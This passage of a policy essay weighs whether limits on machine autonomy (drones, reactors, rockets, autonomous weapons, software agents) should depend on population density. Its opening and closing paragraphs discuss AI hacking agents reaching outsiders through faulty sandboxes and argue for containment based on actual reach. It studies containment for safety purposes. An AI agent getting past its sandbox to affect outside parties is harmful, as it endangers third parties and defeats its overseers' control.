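A graded limit for software agents has the same problem. If the limit depends on the environment an agent was assigned, an agent in a faulty sandbox is treated as unable to reach anyone. Suppose a company runs 100,000 hacking tests and accidentally leaves one in 1,000 connected to the internet. If one in five connected runs affects outsiders, as in the British test, about 20 runs will do so, rather than the zero expected from the assigned environment. Checking before each run would reduce that to about one if the check caught 95% of the faulty connections.

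The limit should therefore depend on the environment the agent can actually reach, and an environment that nobody has checked should count as online. European drone rules similarly make operators account for crowded places near the flight area. For an agent, the equivalent of that nearby area is everything it could reach if its sandbox failed, so the most capable hacking models would need the strongest containment even in tests that involve no outsiders.

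Listing the permitted websites is not enough either. A careful developer might well have put the Medicare portal on such a list because it publishes figures on medical spending. But the same server held non-public files, so the limit would have had to cover those files too.

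## Is environment a sound basis for graded limits on autonomy?

Environment is a good basis for a default limit on autonomy, because any mistake does more harm in a crowd and because officials can check a place more easily than a machine's judgement. But it is a poor basis for the whole rule, because officials can't tell from density whether a human supervisor would prevent mistakes or add to them. If a machine makes fewer mistakes without supervision, it should have more autonomy in crowded places.

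Regulators can answer most objections to density limits by adding other limits, such as a cap on the risk to each person. The hardest problems arise in war, where a limit based on civilian density could give an army a reason to drive civilians away.

### The case for starting with the place

Even a regulator who knows almost nothing about a new drone can expect its crashes to hurt fewer people over farmland than over a city, unless it crashes far more often over farmland.

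People can also check many environments in advance. An inspector can walk round a minefield's fence, and an engineer can look for real customers' addresses in a test database. Narrowing the environment makes outcomes easier to predict too. The ICRC argues that commanders can assess every possible strike by an autonomous weapon only if strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings reduce the number of possible outcomes.

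Rules about place are also easier to enforce. A police officer who finds a driverless car outside its approved streets can tell that the company broke the rule without understanding the car's software. Proving that the car drives badly could take data from millions of miles, and the next software update might make that data obsolete.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long used a limit of this kind. It advises that the population density around a new reactor should not exceed 500 people per square mile (about 190 per square kilometre), averaged over any distance out to 20 miles. That allows about 1,600 people within one mile, 157,000 within ten miles and 628,000 within 20. Anyone with a map and census data can check whether a site meets the limit without knowing how the reactor works.

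But a fixed density limit treats safe and dangerous machines alike. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide* (2024) added alternatives for advanced reactors, which the law firm Pillsbury says let operators justify a site by the reactor's safety features and accident scenarios instead of meeting the limit. As machines become safer, an unchanged limit forbids more activities that would be safe.

### When a supervisor is worth the cost

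Suppose supervision lowers each exposed person's chance of harm by d in one task. With D people per square kilometre and an affected area of A square kilometres, it prevents D × A × d injuries on average. If its cost is equivalent to c expected injuries, it is worth having when

D > c / (A × d)

With c = 0.001, A = 0.5 and d = 5 in a million, the threshold is 400 people per square kilometre. The supervisor prevents 0.0001 injuries per task at 40 people per square kilometre, which is a tenth of c, and 0.01 at 4,000, which is ten times c.

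To get c, someone has to convert money and delay into an equivalent number of injuries. If supervision costs £10 per task and society would spend £10,000 to prevent an injury, c is 0.001. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, used about £1 million as its benchmark for preventing a death. At that value, if d referred to deaths instead of injuries, £10 would equal 0.00001 deaths, and the threshold would fall to 4 people per square kilometre. How badly the machine could hurt someone can therefore matter as much as how many people are nearby.

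The formula treats d as constant, but supervisors probably catch fewer errors when crowding forces them to decide faster. If d were inversely proportional to density, the supervisor would prevent no more injuries in a city than in a village. A regulator might then do better to shrink the area or slow the machine than to require another approval.

d can also be negative, because people sometimes override a machine that was right. Suppose supervision raises each person's chance of harm by 2 in a million. At 40 people per square kilometre it causes 0.00004 extra injuries per task, and at 4,000 it causes 0.004. Crowding then strengthens the case for autonomy. Density multiplies the supervisor's effect, good or bad, and only data on errors with and without supervision can show which it is.

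### Could machines spare civilians?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), gives reasons to think that removing human judgement could eventually make war safer for civilians. A frightened soldier may shoot at an approaching figure to be safe, but a robot can wait, because its commander can accept losing it. Fear and anger don't distort its targeting, and it could combine reports from many sensors faster than a person could.

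Arkin also points to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He cites it as a likely factor in the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He thinks there might be a moral duty to use robots if they obeyed the law of war better than soldiers do. He compares this to Human Rights Watch's view that armies had a moral imperative to use precision-guided weapons in cities. The comparison is imperfect because a guided bomb helps an army hit a target that someone has chosen, whereas an autonomous weapon also selects the target.

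On this argument, the benefit would be greatest where there are most civilians. Yet Arkin (2015) recommends using such robots in intense wars between states and not in counterinsurgencies, so that they seldom meet civilians. One of his suggested missions, clearing rooms, fits this aim badly, since a room may contain a family. He also wants soldiers to work alongside the robots and be able to override them. His recommendation is consistent with the argument, because if nobody knows whether supervision helps, a trial with few civilians nearby limits the damage from a wrong guess. But success in a desert would be little evidence of how well a robot recognises civilians.

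The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), accepts part of Arkin's case. He thinks autonomous weapons might distinguish targets reliably in restricted settings, such as operations against submarines, aircraft or tanks in a defined area, but doubts that they could do so in cities for the foreseeable future. Machine perception has improved greatly since then, and driverless cars now travel among pedestrians every day. However, these cars have to avoid everyone, so their success doesn't show that a weapon could work out whom it may attack.

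Sparrow also rejects the comparison with ordinary soldiers. He argues that an army couldn't excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that others kill three, because the standard for protecting civilians from deliberate or negligent attack is perfection. That is a reasonable demand to make of a soldier, who can choose not to shoot. It is less helpful to a commander who must choose between two lawful ways of attacking that will both sometimes go wrong, and who should surely care which one kills fewer civilians.

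Better machines also won't protect civilians unless someone builds and uses them for that purpose. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, agrees that machines could comply with the law better than people, but worries that too few armies are investing in this. Conroy adds that people meticulously planned some of the most shocking AI-enabled harms to civilians in current wars, and that the AI worked as they intended. Adding a supervisor won't prevent harm that the supervisor's commanders have already accepted.

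### Dignity and responsibility

Some critics would object even to a machine that never hit the wrong target. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes their view that letting machines decide to kill violates human dignity regardless of the outcome. Sparrow develops this view from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that soldiers must treat even their enemies as people. When an autonomous weapon selects someone to attack, nobody seems to have considered whether that person should die.

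Sparrow sees a difficulty with this argument. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates usually doesn't know who is there either, so perhaps an officer who launches an autonomous weapon relates to the victims in the same way. He therefore relies more on what using such a weapon expresses. Armies may not mutilate corpses, although the dead feel nothing, because it shows contempt for them. He thinks widespread revulsion at killer robots shows that people see their use as similarly disrespectful. His argument then depends partly on public attitudes, which could change.

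If the dignity argument succeeds, it applies to a lone soldier in a desert as much as to a crowd. It supports a ban everywhere on weapons that target people, but gives no reason to relax that ban as civilian density falls. It also barely applies to a delivery drone, which isn't meant to hurt anyone.

The argument from responsibility is that when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, the machine, the commander and the designer may all be blameless. According to a project page from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, however, regulation can assign the responsibility. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that the crucial question is whether the technology redistributes risk fairly.

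The law can specify in advance who is accountable for a mistake, though that may not satisfy someone who thinks a person should have made the decision. Limits based on place could help assign that accountability. If a named officer has to certify that an area was empty at noon, investigators know whom to ask when it wasn't. But the officer can be held accountable only for the check, not for a software fault that nobody could have found.

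### Should people in empty places get less protection?

A rule that considers only total harm can leave rural people worse off. Suppose a drone has a 6 in a million chance per flight of injuring each person within range when it flies alone and a 1 in a million chance when supervised. If the rule requires supervision only above 400 people per square kilometre, the drone flies alone over a village and supervised over a city. If each resident is within range of 50 flights a year, a villager's annual risk of injury is 3 in 10,000, six times a city resident's risk of 1 in 20,000, because the villager has fewer neighbours.

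The argument for allowing less supervision in sparsely populated areas is that supervisors are scarce. Moving one from a village with 40 people per square kilometre to a city with 4,000 protects a hundred times as many people per flight, so dividing supervision equally would lead to more injuries overall.

The objection is that the villager didn't agree to bear the extra risk for other people's benefit. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, notes that many philosophers accept a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm, but that attempts to define that right exactly run into "notorious puzzles". A right against every risk, for example, would forbid anyone to drive past the villager's house.

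HSE criticises both approaches when regulators use them alone. Comparing costs and benefits sets no upper limit on anyone's risk, while guaranteeing everyone a level of protection can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. HSE therefore combined them. It treated a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as generally unacceptable for members of the public who bear it in the wider interest of society. It considered risks below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these limits, people must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

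A cap on individual risk, like the one in the rocket-launch rules, would also work for the drone. If each person's risk of injury were capped at 1 in 10,000 a year, the company could make at most 16 unsupervised flights a year within range of any one villager. To fly more often, it could spread out its routes or pay for supervision. Some people would still face more risk than others below the cap, but this seems easier to justify if the flights bring medicine to the village than if they only pass over it on the way to the city.

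### Hospitals, power stations and moving crowds

Density also doesn't reflect differences in how vulnerable people are. Suppose there are 300 patients per square kilometre around a hospital, and supervision prevents three times as much harm per patient as per healthy adult because patients can't get out of the way. The supervision threshold then falls from 400 people per square kilometre to about 133, so the hospital needs a supervisor even though the general rule wouldn't require one.

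A headcount also misses damage to infrastructure such as power stations. For rocket launches, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria* separately limits the chance of disabling a critical asset to 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000 for a critical payload, however few people are nearby. Federal agencies identify the assets they depend on. HSE also applied different criteria to schools, hospitals and old people's homes when it advised on building near hazardous sites. These limits are still based on the environment, but they require a list of important places as well as a headcount.

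The number of people in a place can change. Each year a fair brings about 50,000 people to the central streets of Pinner, a suburb of London, and organisers know about this crowd months ahead. HSE studied the fair in 1993 by watching workers set up, run and dismantle the rides. Its staff ranked the dangers on a five-point scale instead of calculating them, and found significant improvements when they returned the next year.

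Where crowds are less predictable, permission to act alone could expire after a set time. Suppose the limit is 400 people per square kilometre, and the density is 300 and rising by 50 an hour. It will reach the limit in two hours, but if the count could be 50 too low, the permission should last only one hour.

Launch companies can calculate risk in advance for all foreseeable conditions, or during the countdown with the best available data. Under a similar rule for drones, a company without a live count of the people in the area would have to plan for the busiest foreseeable hour, while a company with a live count could plan for the smaller number present on a quiet morning. This would give companies a reason to collect the data.

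### Hiding among civilians and emptying the land

An enemy might respond to limits on autonomous weapons by moving closer to civilians. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, writes in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that fighters already hide among civilians in modern wars. Any estimate of how much the limits would add to this is a guess, because states haven't yet agreed to them in a treaty.

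The best reply is that a limit on autonomy still allows the attack. Suppose an autonomous weapon has a 60% chance of destroying a radar and a supervised one has a 50% chance. Parking the radar beside a market would lower the attacker's chance by 10 percentage points if the rule required supervision near civilians, and by 60 if it banned all attacks there. The reply is weaker if the enemy can jam the supervised weapon's radio link, because the market might then protect the radar almost completely, unless the attacker had another lawful way to strike.

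Attackers would also have an incentive to drive civilians out, because an army that may use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians could then use them in more places. Sparrow mentions possibly using these weapons in areas that civilians have had enough warning to leave, but calls this more controversial than using them underwater or in the air. In Vietnam's free-fire zones, troops wrongly assumed that all the civilians had left.

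A better rule would count the people observed in the area and never subtract people because they received a warning. It would also count the harm of displacing people. If an army forces 10,000 people out and one in 1,000 dies from cold or lack of medical care, ten people die, but a formula that uses only the area's final density omits those deaths.

Launch companies also clear areas to meet their risk caps, and they must state in their analysis how long each area has to stay clear. People can return after the launch, so clearing a beach for an afternoon is much easier to justify than clearing a district for the length of a war.

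### Leaving the assigned environment

If a machine can stray, the population density of its assigned area may have little bearing on the harm to expect from it. Suppose a drone works over farmland with 10 people per square kilometre but has a 1% chance of drifting over a town with 5,000 per square kilometre. The average density below it is about 60, six times the assigned figure. If the fault that makes it drift also makes it ten times as likely to hurt each person below, the expected harm is the same as for a normal flight over about 510 people per square kilometre. That is above the threshold of 400, so the drone should have a supervisor even though its assigned area is sparsely populated.

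The Code of Federal Regulations gives launch companies several ways to deal with this. One is physical containment, where the rocket doesn't have enough energy for its hazards to reach beyond an area the company has cleared. Another is to abort the flight if the rocket crosses a safety limit, or if its tracking data become invalid and it might cross one. The company must also set the limits so that aborting doesn't put more people at risk than continuing the flight.

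Physical containment is the more dependable of these methods, because it works even if the software is wrong. A drone with enough battery for 5 kilometres can't reach a town 10 kilometres away. The equivalent for software is to disconnect it from the network. The ICRC points out that enemies may hack or deceive an autonomous weapon, which makes it inherently less reliable than a similar machine in peacetime, so armies need such measures most.

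### Three forms of rule

A regulator could ban unsupervised operation above a set population density, require more supervision in steps as density rises, or cap expected harm. The table applies these rules to the drone described earlier, which can affect 0.5 square kilometres per flight. The cap is 0.0012 expected injuries per flight, the expected number from an unsupervised flight at 400 people per square kilometre.

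| Rule | Farmland, 40 people per sq km | Suburb, 900 | City, 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unsupervised flight above 400 | Flies alone | Needs a supervisor | Needs a supervisor |
| Tiers that change at 400 and 4,000 | Flies alone | One person watches five drones | One person watches each drone |
| At most 0.0012 expected injuries | Flies alone | Needs a supervisor | Can't fly, even with a supervisor |

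Under the ceiling, the drone can't make the city flight because it would cause 0.003 expected injuries even with a supervisor. The company could make the flight lawful by shortening the route so that it affects at most 0.2 square kilometres.

Suppose engineers build a drone with only a 0.3 in a million chance of injuring each person when it flies alone. The expected harm over the city falls to 0.0009, so the ceiling allows it to fly alone in all three places. The ban and the tiers still require a supervisor in the suburb and the city. But a supervisor could lower each person's risk by at most 0.3 in a million, which would be worth the cost only above about 6,700 people per square kilometre.

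The ceiling is therefore the fairest to good machines, but it needs the most data. Suppose builders have just finished a housing estate, and all anyone knows is that it has between 500 and 3,000 people per square kilometre:

- The ban requires a supervisor, because even the lowest estimate is above 400.
- The tiers put the whole range in the middle tier, so the uncertainty makes no difference.
- The ceiling rules out flying alone. With a supervisor, the expected harm is between 0.00025 and 0.0015, so the flight may or may not be lawful. The regulator should assume the higher figure until someone counts the residents.

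If nobody has estimated the density, a cautious regulator would treat the estate as above the line, or put it in the top tier. Under the ceiling rule, the company couldn't show that it complied, so it shouldn't fly.

When data about the machine are missing, the ban and the tiers can still be applied because they don't use its error rate, but they may give the wrong result for an unusually dangerous machine. A ceiling can't be applied without an estimate of that rate. For a rocket with fewer than two flights, American rules require an estimate that accounts for earlier vehicles developed and launched in similar circumstances. A new kind of AI agent may have no good equivalent. HSE's principle is sensible here, that a lack of evidence of risk doesn't show that the risk is absent.

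Tiers look like the best default because they need only rough data and can set different limits for a suburb and a stadium. Operators who have measured their machine's error rate in similar surroundings could ask to use the ceiling instead, as the NRC now offers alternatives to its density limit. Tiers and the ceiling would both need the individual cap to protect people with few neighbours. A software agent whose reach nobody has checked would start in the top tier.
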